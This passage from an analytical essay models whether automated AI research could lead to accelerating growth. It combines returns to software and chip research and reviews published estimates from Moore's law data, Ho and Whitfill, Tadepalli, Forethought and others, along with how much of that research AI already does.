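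The general condition is that growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above 1. The same test works for two technologies or twenty. (It equals the sum of the $r$ values here because both $\beta$s are 1. With other $\beta$s, the two numbers can differ, but they cross 1 at the same point.)

For two technologies, there is a formula that separates the direct effects from the indirect ones. If $a$ and $d$ are each technology's effect on itself, and $b$ and $c$ are their effects on each other, and neither $a$ nor $d$ is above 1, growth accelerates when

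$$a + d - ad + bc > 1$$

This is the product condition with its terms rearranged. In the example, the first three terms come to 0.88, and the two technologies' effects on each other add 0.42. Each technology's effect on itself isn't enough to cause acceleration, so all of the acceleration depends on their effects on each other.

The slides apply the same formula to an ordinary economy, in which knowledge and physical capital help each other grow. With the slides' best guesses, the left-hand side is −0.94. This is far below 1, mostly because new ideas in the economy as a whole quickly get harder to find.

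Cunningham and colleagues also give a simpler rule for models in which only one thing accumulates, such as software on a fixed stock of chips. They multiply the strengths of all the steps along each loop, then add the results. When two or more things accumulate, they can grow at different speeds, so this rule no longer works directly and the eigenvalue is needed instead. Their calculations are mostly about software, and they leave a model with separate software, hardware and data research for future work.

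### A reproduction number for AI research

An outbreak's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. The outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes an equivalent ratio for AI research. The numerator is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, counting only the part of the gain that survives testing, training and deployment. The denominator is how much harder the improvement makes the next one to find.

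For one technology in Jones's equation, a 1% improvement raises research productivity by $f\lambda$ percent through the extra AI labour and lowers it by $\beta$ percent because the easier ideas are gone. The ratio of the gain to the loss is the familiar quantity $f\lambda/\beta$, or $f \times r$.

Burtsev extends the reproduction number to several research groups that learn from each other, again using the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. A network's reproduction number can be above 1 even if every group's own number is below 1. In one illustrative scenario, three groups that are all below 1 share their improvements freely and take 2.8 years to get from the model's threshold for artificial general intelligence to its threshold for superintelligence. In another, the leading group starts at exactly 1 but the groups share little, and the same step takes 6.1 years despite more research effort.

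The groups in these scenarios are laboratories or countries. Hardware appears separately, as a limit on which systems anyone can run, so Burtsev's paper doesn't model a joint loop, but its mathematics can describe one. If software research and chip research replace two of the groups, and Jones's equation sets how quickly each gets harder, the network's reproduction number is exactly $f_S\,r_S + f_H\,r_H$. Burtsev chose the values in the scenarios for illustration, so they aren't evidence that the real sum is above 1. In those scenarios, research gets harder at an increasing rate as it nears a limit, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 even if it has been well above it.

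### When the returns don't simply add up

The sum condition depends on AI labour being software times compute, so doubling either one must have exactly the same effect on research, whatever the level of the other. The software measure therefore has to count extra copies, as Davidson and Houlden's does. An $r_S$ based on test scores could be high or low depending on the scale of the test, and adding it to an $r_H$ based on computing power per dollar would make no sense. Ord notes, for example, that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

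Even with the right units, doubling hardware might be worth more than doubling software, because better chips can also train smarter AI researchers. If doubling hardware quality were worth two doublings of AI labour, $r_H$ would count twice in the sum. Forethought guesses that the effect is about this large.

A more serious problem is that some software improvements only work well with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the simple product is wrong as a description of past progress. To show how much this could matter, they give an extreme alternative:

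$$\text{capabilities} = \min(\text{software}, \text{compute}) \times \text{compute}$$

In this formula, better software helps only until its level matches the level of compute. Further software improvements then have no effect until there is more compute, so a software-only singularity is impossible, however high $r_S$ is.

If the formula describes AI labour, whether a joint singularity occurs can depend on which $r$ value belongs to software and which to hardware. Suppose $r_S$ is 0.9 and $r_H$ is 0.3. The sum is 1.2, but software soon gets ahead of compute, and from then on only better chips increase AI labour. Each doubling of hardware quality now quadruples AI labour, so the condition becomes $2r_H > 1$, which fails because $2r_H$ is only 0.6. If the values are swapped, software stays behind compute, the ordinary condition $r_S + r_H > 1$ applies, and growth accelerates. Growth also still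 accelerates in the worked example, because although software gets ahead of compute, $r_H$ is 0.6 and so $2r_H$ is 1.2.

The real relationship is probably less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large amounts of compute because their companies kept buying more of it. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that would be useful only on computers nobody had. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have found different improvements. Past data can't settle this, because the amount of compute has never stopped growing for long enough to test it.

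The sum condition also treats each $r$ as constant. Cunningham and colleagues instead expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stops accelerating. One cause is that AI may be good at improving only some parts of the software. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Another cause is that some parts are already close to their limits. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

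In the worked example, a joint spurt would last for 15 doublings of AI labour if each $r$ fell by 0.02 whenever its own technology doubled. A doubling of either technology also doubles AI labour, so the sum of the two $r$ values falls by 0.02 with each doubling of AI labour, and drops from 1.3 to 1 after 15. By then, a little under 13 years have passed and AI labour has grown about 33,000-fold, although its growth rate has only roughly doubled. Even this modest acceleration matters a lot, because at a constant 50% a year AI labour would have grown only about 600-fold in that time.

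Ord objects more generally that the equations assume research follows a power law, in which each doubling has the same proportional effect no matter how many came before. Without that assumption, no measurement over a limited range can show whether growth will reach a singularity, because weaker returns now could be followed by stronger ones later, or the other way round. For example, monthly growth rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on would never take the total to infinity at a finite date, though the first few months might look like the start of a singularity. Ord still counts returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion. Under the sum condition, then, a total of 1.3 is a reason to expect acceleration soon, but a much weaker reason to expect it to continue. A total close to 1 is weak evidence either way, because the available measurements are too rough to show whether the true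 value is above or below 1.

The two $r$ values could also both be wrong for the same reason. Forethought points out that if extra intelligence doesn't help much with research, perhaps because people are already close to other limits, every loop is weaker than expected. If $r_S$ is an overestimate, then $r_H$ probably is too, and adding the two values makes the error larger instead of averaging it out.

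Forethought's odds take this into account. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, it gives the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating alone, the chip technology loop about 65%, and the two together about 75%. The 75% must include every case in which the chip technology loop would accelerate alone, so at most 10 percentage points remain for cases in which the two loops accelerate only together.

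## Estimating the returns to software research

Whether software could accelerate without better chips, and how much help it would need from them otherwise, depends mostly on $r_S$. Nobody can observe $r_S$ directly, but two growth rates are enough to calculate it. When research inputs grow at a steady rate $g_R$, software efficiency settles into growing at $r_S$ times that rate. If its growth rate is $g_A$, then

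$$r_S = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

The division is easy. The hard part is deciding what counts as software efficiency and what counts as a research input.

### What happens if you forget the experiments

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that the training efficiency of language models grows at about 1.1 a year, and that OpenAI's staff has grown at about 0.85 a year since the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. These rates are continuously compounded, so growth of 1.1 a year is roughly a tripling. If staff were the only research input, $r_S$ would be 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.29, and software could accelerate alone.

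But OpenAI's spending on compute grew even faster, at about 1.3 a year, and its researchers used some of that compute to run more experiments. Dividing by staff growth alone credits researchers with progress that came from the extra experiments. To count both inputs, Ho and Whitfill weight each one by its share of the research budget. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes compute's share 59%. A broader calculation that includes staff equity gives about 75%, so they settle on 67%. Research inputs then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, and $r_S$ is 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96. Leaving out experiment compute inflated the estimate by about a third, from just below the threshold to well above it.

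The figure of 0.96 still assumes that experiment compute keeps growing along with labour. If compute stopped growing but kept its two-thirds weight, only a third of the benefit would remain, and Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their central estimates would fall below 1. Whether extra labour could replace the missing experiments is a separate question.

Davidson gives a reason to make the correction smaller. The most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model, and those training runs have grown with the supply of compute, so companies can't run many more of these experiments than they used to. Davidson still lowered a median estimate of $r_S$ to about 3 because of growing experiment compute, and lowered it again because a fixed stock of chips would offer no new scales of hardware at which to find easy ideas.

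### The published estimates

Chess programs provide unusually good data because their ratings record their strength at many points in time. For most AI software, researchers have only an average growth rate over a whole period. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, which developed methods for estimating returns to research and applied them to chess and other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports their estimate for chess as 0.83, with a range that reaches just above 1.

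In March 2025, Forethought compared how quickly different kinds of software had become more efficient. The compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language translation it halved every 4 to 6 months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, and the amount of text a dollar could buy doubled about every 3.6 months. The second figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so Forethought used a doubling time of about 6 months as a compromise. It then compared software progress with growth in the number of human researchers. Using 6 months instead of 8 raises $r_S$ by a third.

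Davidson and Houlden started from similar evidence. They lowered the estimate to allow for compute bottlenecks and raised it because AI would become smarter as well as more numerous. Their $r$ therefore already applies when compute stays fixed, unlike the 0.96 in the example.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated returns for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as the research input. The ranges below are 90% intervals for their estimates and a 95% interval for chess. The other two ranges are closer to informed judgements.

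| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought | Efficiency trends in several fields | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Mainly computer vision, then adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning papers | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
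| Ho and Whitfill | Language model papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

These six estimates are not all independent. Davidson and Houlden say that their estimate and Forethought's both draw heavily on the 2024 work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. Ho also worked on the last three estimates in the table.

Some of the quoted probabilities are also less informative than they sound. Davidson and Houlden think software progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after full automation. Their model spreads the probability evenly between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, and about 58% of that range lies above 1. The 60% therefore follows from where they put the ends of the range. With a lower end of 0.3, it would have been about 52%.

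The language model estimate is the only one whose range lies entirely above the threshold, and it depends heavily on using paper counts to measure research inputs. With OpenAI's staff and compute as the inputs instead, the estimate was 0.96, about half as large. Neither measure is clearly right. Paper counts miss ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Company figures leave out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think that labour and compute have grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise $r_S$.

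Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates for AI measure software progress by training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running models. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main phase of training, and including them would raise $r_S$.

Estimating the speed of acceleration from these results is even harder. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, and calculate that software progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But a $\lambda$ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ is about right even though the data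 can't determine each value separately. If the ratio stays the same but $\lambda$ is 0.6, the middle value that Davidson and Houlden use, the same speed-up takes about three years.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

All these estimates treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can always replace a genius. Tadepalli considers this implausible and separates two kinds of software progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, the automation share $f_S$. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Improvement on a task AI can already do counts as efficiency.

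With compute and the number of human researchers both fixed, progress accelerates only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more of the same tasks, but the tasks that people still have to do hold up research. Improving capability alone lets AI do more kinds of tasks, but the same amount of AI labour is spread across all of them.

Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both must be above 1. The efficiency returns are close to the usual $r_S$. The capability returns apply the same measure to the limit that human tasks put on research. With $L$ human researchers and unlimited AI labour, research effort could not rise above

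$$\frac{L}{(1-f_S)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another, and is 0 if research needs all tasks in fixed proportions. At Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the limit almost sixfold.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth as a weighted average of four rates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This gives 1.17 a year. The other half is split equally among training efficiency for language models (0.99), training efficiency for image recognition (0.92), and an estimate for language models that excludes improvements whose benefits grow with the scale of computing (0.09). The average is 0.92. Staff at leading AI companies grew at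 about 0.86 a year, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability returns are harder to estimate, because no public list shows every AI research task and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software and the rest to compute. To estimate how much work longer horizons automate, Tadepalli also needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. METR's timings of people doing 96 tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting estimate of the capability returns is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

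That looks safely above 1, but the 60% figure rests on limited evidence. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can take months. If Tadepalli's method includes every task longer than one hour, instead of only those longer than four, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns drop to about 1.4.

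Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying the uncertain inputs over the range of published evidence. The returns for capability and efficiency were both above 1 in 49% of the simulations, which means progress accelerated. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the evidence is too poor to support a precise probability.

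The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations. Software accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software accelerates, while knowing the growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none.

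Better statistics might not be enough, because past software progress always happened alongside growing compute. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. For example, someone could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Testing whether the improvements still work at the largest scale would require a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford.

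Tadepalli's model doesn't include experiment compute. It also assumes that people always do some share of the research tasks, however small, so it can't describe full automation.

### If compute could grow

Tadepalli holds compute fixed because chips are unlikely to be part of the feedback loop on the short timescales people worry about. A joint singularity might take longer, so the effect of growing compute in the same model also matters. The answer here is an inference from Tadepalli's equations, not a result from the paper.

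In this model too, AI labour is efficiency multiplied by compute. If AI also improves hardware quality, the requirement that the efficiency returns be above 1 therefore becomes the sum condition, with the efficiency returns in place of the software term:

$$\text{efficiency returns} + f_H\,r_H > 1$$

The capability condition still applies, because running more copies of an AI doesn't help with tasks it can't do. However, companies could also use the extra compute to train more capable models. That would restore some of the 54% of time horizon growth that came from compute, which Tadepalli's calculation leaves out.

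If the hardware term, $f_H r_H$, were 0.3, a number chosen only for illustration, the efficiency returns would need to be above 0.7 instead of 1. With Tadepalli's ranges, about 84% of simulations meet the lower threshold, compared with 56% for the original one. The share that meets both conditions would rise from 49% to roughly 70%, even without counting any gain in capability from larger training runs.

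Historical estimates of software progress would also be more trustworthy if compute kept growing. The rate of 0.09 a year in Tadepalli's average comes from researchers who retrained old language models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If software on a fixed stock of chips improved at only 0.09 a year, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic, since researchers with fixed compute would look for different ideas. But it shows how much the progress assumed in a software-only forecast might depend on past growth in compute. Better chips alone would provide only part of that growth, because companies have also been buying more chips.

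### A check on the joint model

In their joint model, Davidson and colleagues set $r_S$ at about 1. Their calibration also has the number of software researchers growing by 110% a year. Tadepalli points out that they deduced this growth rate from the rest of their calibration, including the value of $r_S$, rather than measuring it. The rate is close to how fast AI companies have been hiring, but because it was derived partly from $r_S$, it can't be independent evidence for that value.

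They do report a measured figure, which is that headcount at AI laboratories has grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT's release. If $r_S$ is exactly 1 and the number of researchers grows 2.1-fold a year, software must also improve 2.1-fold a year. Dividing the same software progress by the faster headcount growth gives

$$r_S = \frac{\ln 2.1}{\ln 2.4} \approx 0.85$$

Counting the growth of experiment compute would probably lower this further, since compute has grown faster than headcount.

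Laboratory headcount is an imperfect measure, because it includes people who do no research and leaves out everyone who works elsewhere. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by only about 23% a year. Dividing the same software progress by that rate gives an $r_S$ of about 3.6, compared with 0.85 using laboratory headcount. The higher figure is probably much too high for leading AI systems, since many of those people do work that has little effect on them. The laboratory figure seems more accurate, which suggests that an $r_S$ of 1 is slightly optimistic.

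### Why a value near 1 makes chips important

Most of the central estimates of $r_S$ are within a few tenths of 1, and the data are not nearly good enough to tell 0.85 from 1.07. This close to 1, even a small contribution from hardware can decide whether growth accelerates. If $r_S$ is 0.85 and software research is fully automated, growth accelerates when the hardware term is just above 0.15. If AI does only 90% of software research tasks, the term needs to be above about 0.24. Hardware would matter less if $r_S$ were 3, because fully automated software research would then accelerate even without better chips, whereas at 0.2 acceleration would depend almost entirely on chip research.

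Chips would still matter a great deal if $r_S$ were slightly above 1. With $r_S$ at 1.07 and $\lambda$ at 0.6, software accelerates on its own, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and AI labour has to double about 25 times before its growth rate doubles. If AI also does all the chip research, with $r_H$ at only 0.3 and the same $\lambda$, the growth rate eventually doubles about once every six doublings of AI labour.

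## Estimating the returns to hardware research

Most estimates of $r_H$ are far above the 0.3 in the last example. The usual figure is about 5, which means chip research could accelerate by itself if AI did just over a fifth of it. This figure comes from the history of Moore's law, a period when people did the research, and it needs several corrections before it applies to AI.

### How Moore's law gives an estimate of 5

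In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They explain the method in a 2017 working paper with the same title.

Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the number of transistors on a processor. Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. The number on a processor has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Bloom and colleagues treated this rate as constant up to 2014.

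Research effort was harder to measure, because there is no full count of the people who worked on Moore's law. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates it by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment by the average income of male graduates. If a firm spends $10 million on research in a year when graduates earn $100,000, it counts as 100 researchers, even if it employs only 60 and spends the rest on equipment. By this measure, effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year.

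Bloom and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so Jones's research equation gives

$$\beta = \frac{6.8\%}{35\%} \approx 0.2 \qquad\qquad r_H = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{1}{0.2} = 5$$

Counting doublings gives the same answer. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled just over four times. The choice of $\lambda$ doesn't affect $r_H$, because a lower $\lambda$ lowers the estimate of $\beta$ in proportion. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, $\beta$ is 0.15 and $r_H$ is still 5.

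Davidson and colleagues use the same value in their joint model. In their calibration, hardware quality grows by 37% a year and research on it by 7.4%, and 37 / 7.4 = 5. Dividing the rates this way is only right if they are continuously compounded. If they are ordinary yearly percentages, the ratio is ln 1.37 / ln 1.074, or about 4.4. If they worked out the 7.4% from $r_H$, as they did with the growth of software research, it also isn't independent evidence for the value of $r_H$.

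### Why Moore's law needed so many researchers

High returns seem to contradict an 18-fold increase in effort, a puzzle that Bloom and colleagues noticed. The growth each researcher produces fell by 6.8% a year for chips, compared with 5.3% a year for the US economy as a whole, so chips look like the worse case.

But chips also improved far more, so researchers used up far more ideas. Each doubling of transistor density reduced chip researchers' productivity by only about 13%. In the economy as a whole, $\beta$ is 3.4, so each doubling of technology reduces research productivity by about 90%. Chip research got harder quickly because density doubled so many times, which was possible because the industry kept hiring researchers. Bloom and colleagues think demand for better chips grew so fast that the extra research was worth paying for.

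After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the research, argues that it is unsurprising that the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers as the first. These rounder figures also give an $r_H$ slightly above 5.

The same equation implies that if the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, it would have achieved about ten doublings by 2014 instead of 21, and growth would have slowed from 35% a year to less than 9%. To keep growth at 35%, the industry needed about 15% more researchers for each doubling. A chip that is twice as good can run 100% more AI researchers. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, each doubling would therefore take about 57% as long as the one before.

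### Whose research counts

The estimate depends on which firms' spending goes into the total. Bloom and colleagues tried several versions. In the "narrow" ones, they weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors. For Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. In the "broad" version, they counted all research spending by specialised chip companies and used patents only to divide up the spending of conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. Dividing 35% by the growth in effort gives an $r_H$ for each version.

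| Research counted | Growth in effort per year | $r_H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Broad, with the same firms at half weight | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is the least useful. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's measured research spending in 1971, so its growth mostly reflects a start-up becoming a very large company. The other versions give values between about 4.6 and 7.3, all well above 1.

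The choice of wage series makes less difference. More people go to college than in 1971, so the average graduate may be less talented, and average graduate income may understate how much pay has risen for equally good researchers. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) adds one percentage point a year to wage growth to allow for this. On that assumption, effort grew by 5.8% a year, which raises $r_H$ to about 6.

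### From 5 to 4 in Forethought's note

Forethought also starts from 5 in its March 2025 note on whether AI progress will accelerate, but then makes several adjustments. The 5 comes from Davidson's earlier work on takeoff speeds and is based on computing power per dollar instead of transistor counts. According to Forethought's summary of the historical record, computing power per dollar doubled about five times each time all the inputs to hardware research doubled. This starting figure is the only step in the estimate that rests mainly on data.

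Besides people, hardware research needs laboratories, machines and materials, which AI that only thinks would not supply. Forethought therefore assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs. With everything else fixed, doubling the thinking raises total research input by a factor of $2^{0.6}$, or about 52%. That lowers $r_H$ from 5 to 3. Some correction is clearly necessary, but the 60% is an assumption. The method also assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for scarce equipment, and if it can't, 3 is too high.

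Forethought then doubles the estimate to 6 to allow for the smarter AI that better chips can train. This step is a judgement about how much extra compute improves AI, not about how hard chips are to improve. Forethought next lowers the estimate to about 4, because the easiest improvements will be gone by the time AI takes over the research. Finally, it lowers the estimate by an unspecified amount in deference to experts who think current chipmaking methods are near their limits. It still expects the result to be "comfortably above 1".

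The estimates from Moore's law don't include the doubling for smarter AI. Without it, the same one-third reduction lowers Forethought's estimate from 3 to 2. A modeller can instead use 4, which includes the doubling, but would then count the benefits of training on better chips twice if the model also included them elsewhere.

If 4 were a reliable central estimate, Forethought's probability that the chip technology loop would accelerate on its own should be much higher than 65%. Either the last reduction is large or Forethought considers the whole estimate very uncertain.

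### What transistor counts miss

A firm buying chips for AI cares about useful calculations per dollar, and transistor counts can be a poor guide to this. If a new chip has twice as many transistors but costs 50% more, the buyer gets only 33% more transistors per dollar, and some of those may sit idle until data arrives from memory. But a chip designed specially for AI can do more useful calculations with the same number of transistors.

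The online appendix includes a measure of total factor productivity in semiconductor manufacturing, which is how much the industry produces from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. This is closer to what buyers pay for. Bloom and colleagues assumed that research takes five years to affect it and found a $\beta$ of 0.3, so $r_H$ is about 3.3. Because they rounded $\beta$ to one decimal place, $r_H$ could be anywhere from about 2.9 to 4. This estimate is probably a better starting point than 5 for a model of computing per dollar, although it covers the whole semiconductor industry and not just AI chips.

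Prices can also distort the estimate. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* notes that strong demand for AI chips could push their prices back up. During a shortage, computing per dollar might not rise even though researchers were designing much better chips, so an estimate of $r_H$ based on prices would be too low. When the shortage ended, prices would fall without any new research, and the estimate would be too high.

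Computing per dollar can rise for reasons other than research, such as lower costs in a bigger factory, and those gains don't belong in $r_H$. Transistor counts don't have this problem, because a chip has the same number of transistors whether the manufacturer sells a thousand copies or a million.

### Progress from other fields

Chip companies also benefit from research they didn't pay for. Bloom and colleagues give the example of a discovery in another branch of materials science that improves chips. They don't consider this a problem for their argument, because outside discoveries would make chip researchers look more productive, and they found that productivity fell anyway.

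However, advances outside chip research can inflate estimates of $r_H$. If a third of the improvement in chips came from other fields, chip research would have produced only two thirds of it, and an estimated $r_H$ of 5 should be 3.3. The gains might still continue if AI sped up materials science too, but the model would need another feedback loop to account for them.

Missing data from the early years would cause the opposite error. If Bloom and colleagues left out research spending in 1971 but counted similar spending in 2014, effort grew more slowly than they estimated, and $r_H$ is higher. They tried to avoid this by including firms that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, but acknowledge that some of the problem may remain.

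### Would AI researchers get the same returns?

The historical data come from an industry that expanded over decades. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplicated work is less of a problem when research grows gradually than when it doubles in a single year, and AI labour might double that quickly. If rapid growth halved $\lambda$ but left $\beta$ unchanged, $r_H$ would fall from 5 to 2.5. Choosing a lower $\lambda$ for the historical data would not change $r_H$, but here only the future value of $\lambda$ falls.

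A company that hires the best people first has to accept less talented ones as it grows, whereas every copy of an AI system is as good as the first. Bloom and colleagues' method already adjusts for falling talent, because it measures research by spending and less talented researchers are paid less. Their estimate therefore describes the returns to research of constant quality, which suits AI copies quite well.

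The bigger worry is that $\beta$ may not stay at 0.2. Returns can change a lot within one field. Bloom and colleagues found that cancer research became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then much less productive. In 1985, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. Returns to chip research may also fall once researchers run out of ways to shrink transistors, and Forethought thinks that current methods have only about a hundredfold improvement left. A new kind of chip could make improvements easier to find again, but nobody can measure the returns to research on it in advance.

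### What newer data would need to show

Bloom and colleagues' data end in 2014, before the boom in AI chips. In the 2026 calibration, hardware quality still improves about as fast as transistor counts did under Moore's law. But we can't tell whether returns are still high without also knowing how fast research effort is growing. For example, if chips improve by 35% a year while wage-adjusted research spending grows by 25%, $r_H$ is only 1.4.

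| Improvement in computing per dollar | Effort grows 7% a year | Effort grows 15% a year | Effort grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% a year | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 25% a year | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 15% a year | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

These values are based on all research inputs, including equipment, and on the assumption that both rates have been steady for a long time. A few years of fast spending growth would make $r_H$ look too low, because the spending would be counted before the resulting improvements in chips.

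The rising cost of new manufacturing processes could affect either rate. If a new process costs more to develop, the increase counts as research effort. If its factories cost more to build, chips become more expensive and computing per dollar improves more slowly. Both effects lower $r_H$, but also counting the factory costs as research spending would count them twice.

### When the hardware loop would fail alone

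If AI did all the chip research, the hardware loop would stop accelerating by itself when $r_H$ fell below 1. With effort growing at its historical rate of 6.8% a year, this threshold corresponds to progress of 6.8% a year, or one doubling every ten years. If AI supplies only the thinking, and thinking is 60% of the inputs, the loop would stop accelerating sooner, when each doubling took more than about six years.

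Either would be a dramatic slowdown from a doubling every two years. Several smaller corrections together could have the same effect. The estimate based on the industry's productivity is 3.3, and counting only the thinking lowers it to 2. If a third of past gains came from other fields, a share chosen only for illustration, the estimate drops to 1.3. Forethought's one-third reduction for harder ideas in the future then lowers it to 0.9. This leaves out any benefit from training smarter AI, which would raise it back to 1.8 if Forethought's guess is right. A pessimist can therefore get below the threshold of 1 without any extreme assumption, even though 5 looks safely above it.

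Even then, chip research would contribute a lot to a joint singularity. At full automation, an $r_H$ of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum, so $r_S$ would only need to exceed 0.1. If AI did only half the chip research, the hardware term would be 0.45 and $r_S$ would need to exceed 0.55, still well below the 0.85 estimated from laboratory headcount.

The effect on speed is also large. If $r_S$ is 0.85 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, fully automated software research on a fixed stock of chips slows down, and each doubling of AI labour takes about 8% longer than the last. If AI also does all the chip research, with $r_H$ at 0.9 and the same $\lambda$, each doubling eventually takes about 16% less time than the one before.

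## Measuring how much of each kind of research AI already does

The last example assumed that AI does all the research on both software and chips. AI doesn't yet do all the research in either field, so the joint model needs values for $f_S$ and $f_H$, the shares of software and chip research that AI does now. No company publishes either number, though several publish figures that could be mistaken for $f_S$.

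### Why 80% of the code isn't 80% of the research

The automation share $f$ is the total weight of the tasks that AI does. If every task matters equally, this is simply the fraction of tasks that AI does. A task has a weight of 0.15 if doing 1% more of it raises total research effort by 0.15%. A laboratory that spends its money sensibly will put about 15% of its budget into such a task, so budget shares are a rough guide to the weights.

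Suppose writing code has a weight of 0.25. The other 0.75 covers choosing questions, designing experiments, watching training runs and interpreting the results. If AI writes 80% of the code and people do everything else, $f_S$ is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Doubling the AI labour raises research effort by 15%. If $f_S$ were 0.8, the same doubling would raise effort by 74%.

Even 0.2 could be too high, because some lines of code matter more than others. If the 20% that people still write is the hard part, and is worth as much as the other 80%, $f_S$ is only 0.125. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that AI writing 90% of the code would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

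Counting how often staff use AI is even less informative. In a 2025 survey, employees of Anthropic said they used its model Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20%. They also said that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as building nice-to-have tools. Such work adds to the amount AI does without replacing any task that people used to do.

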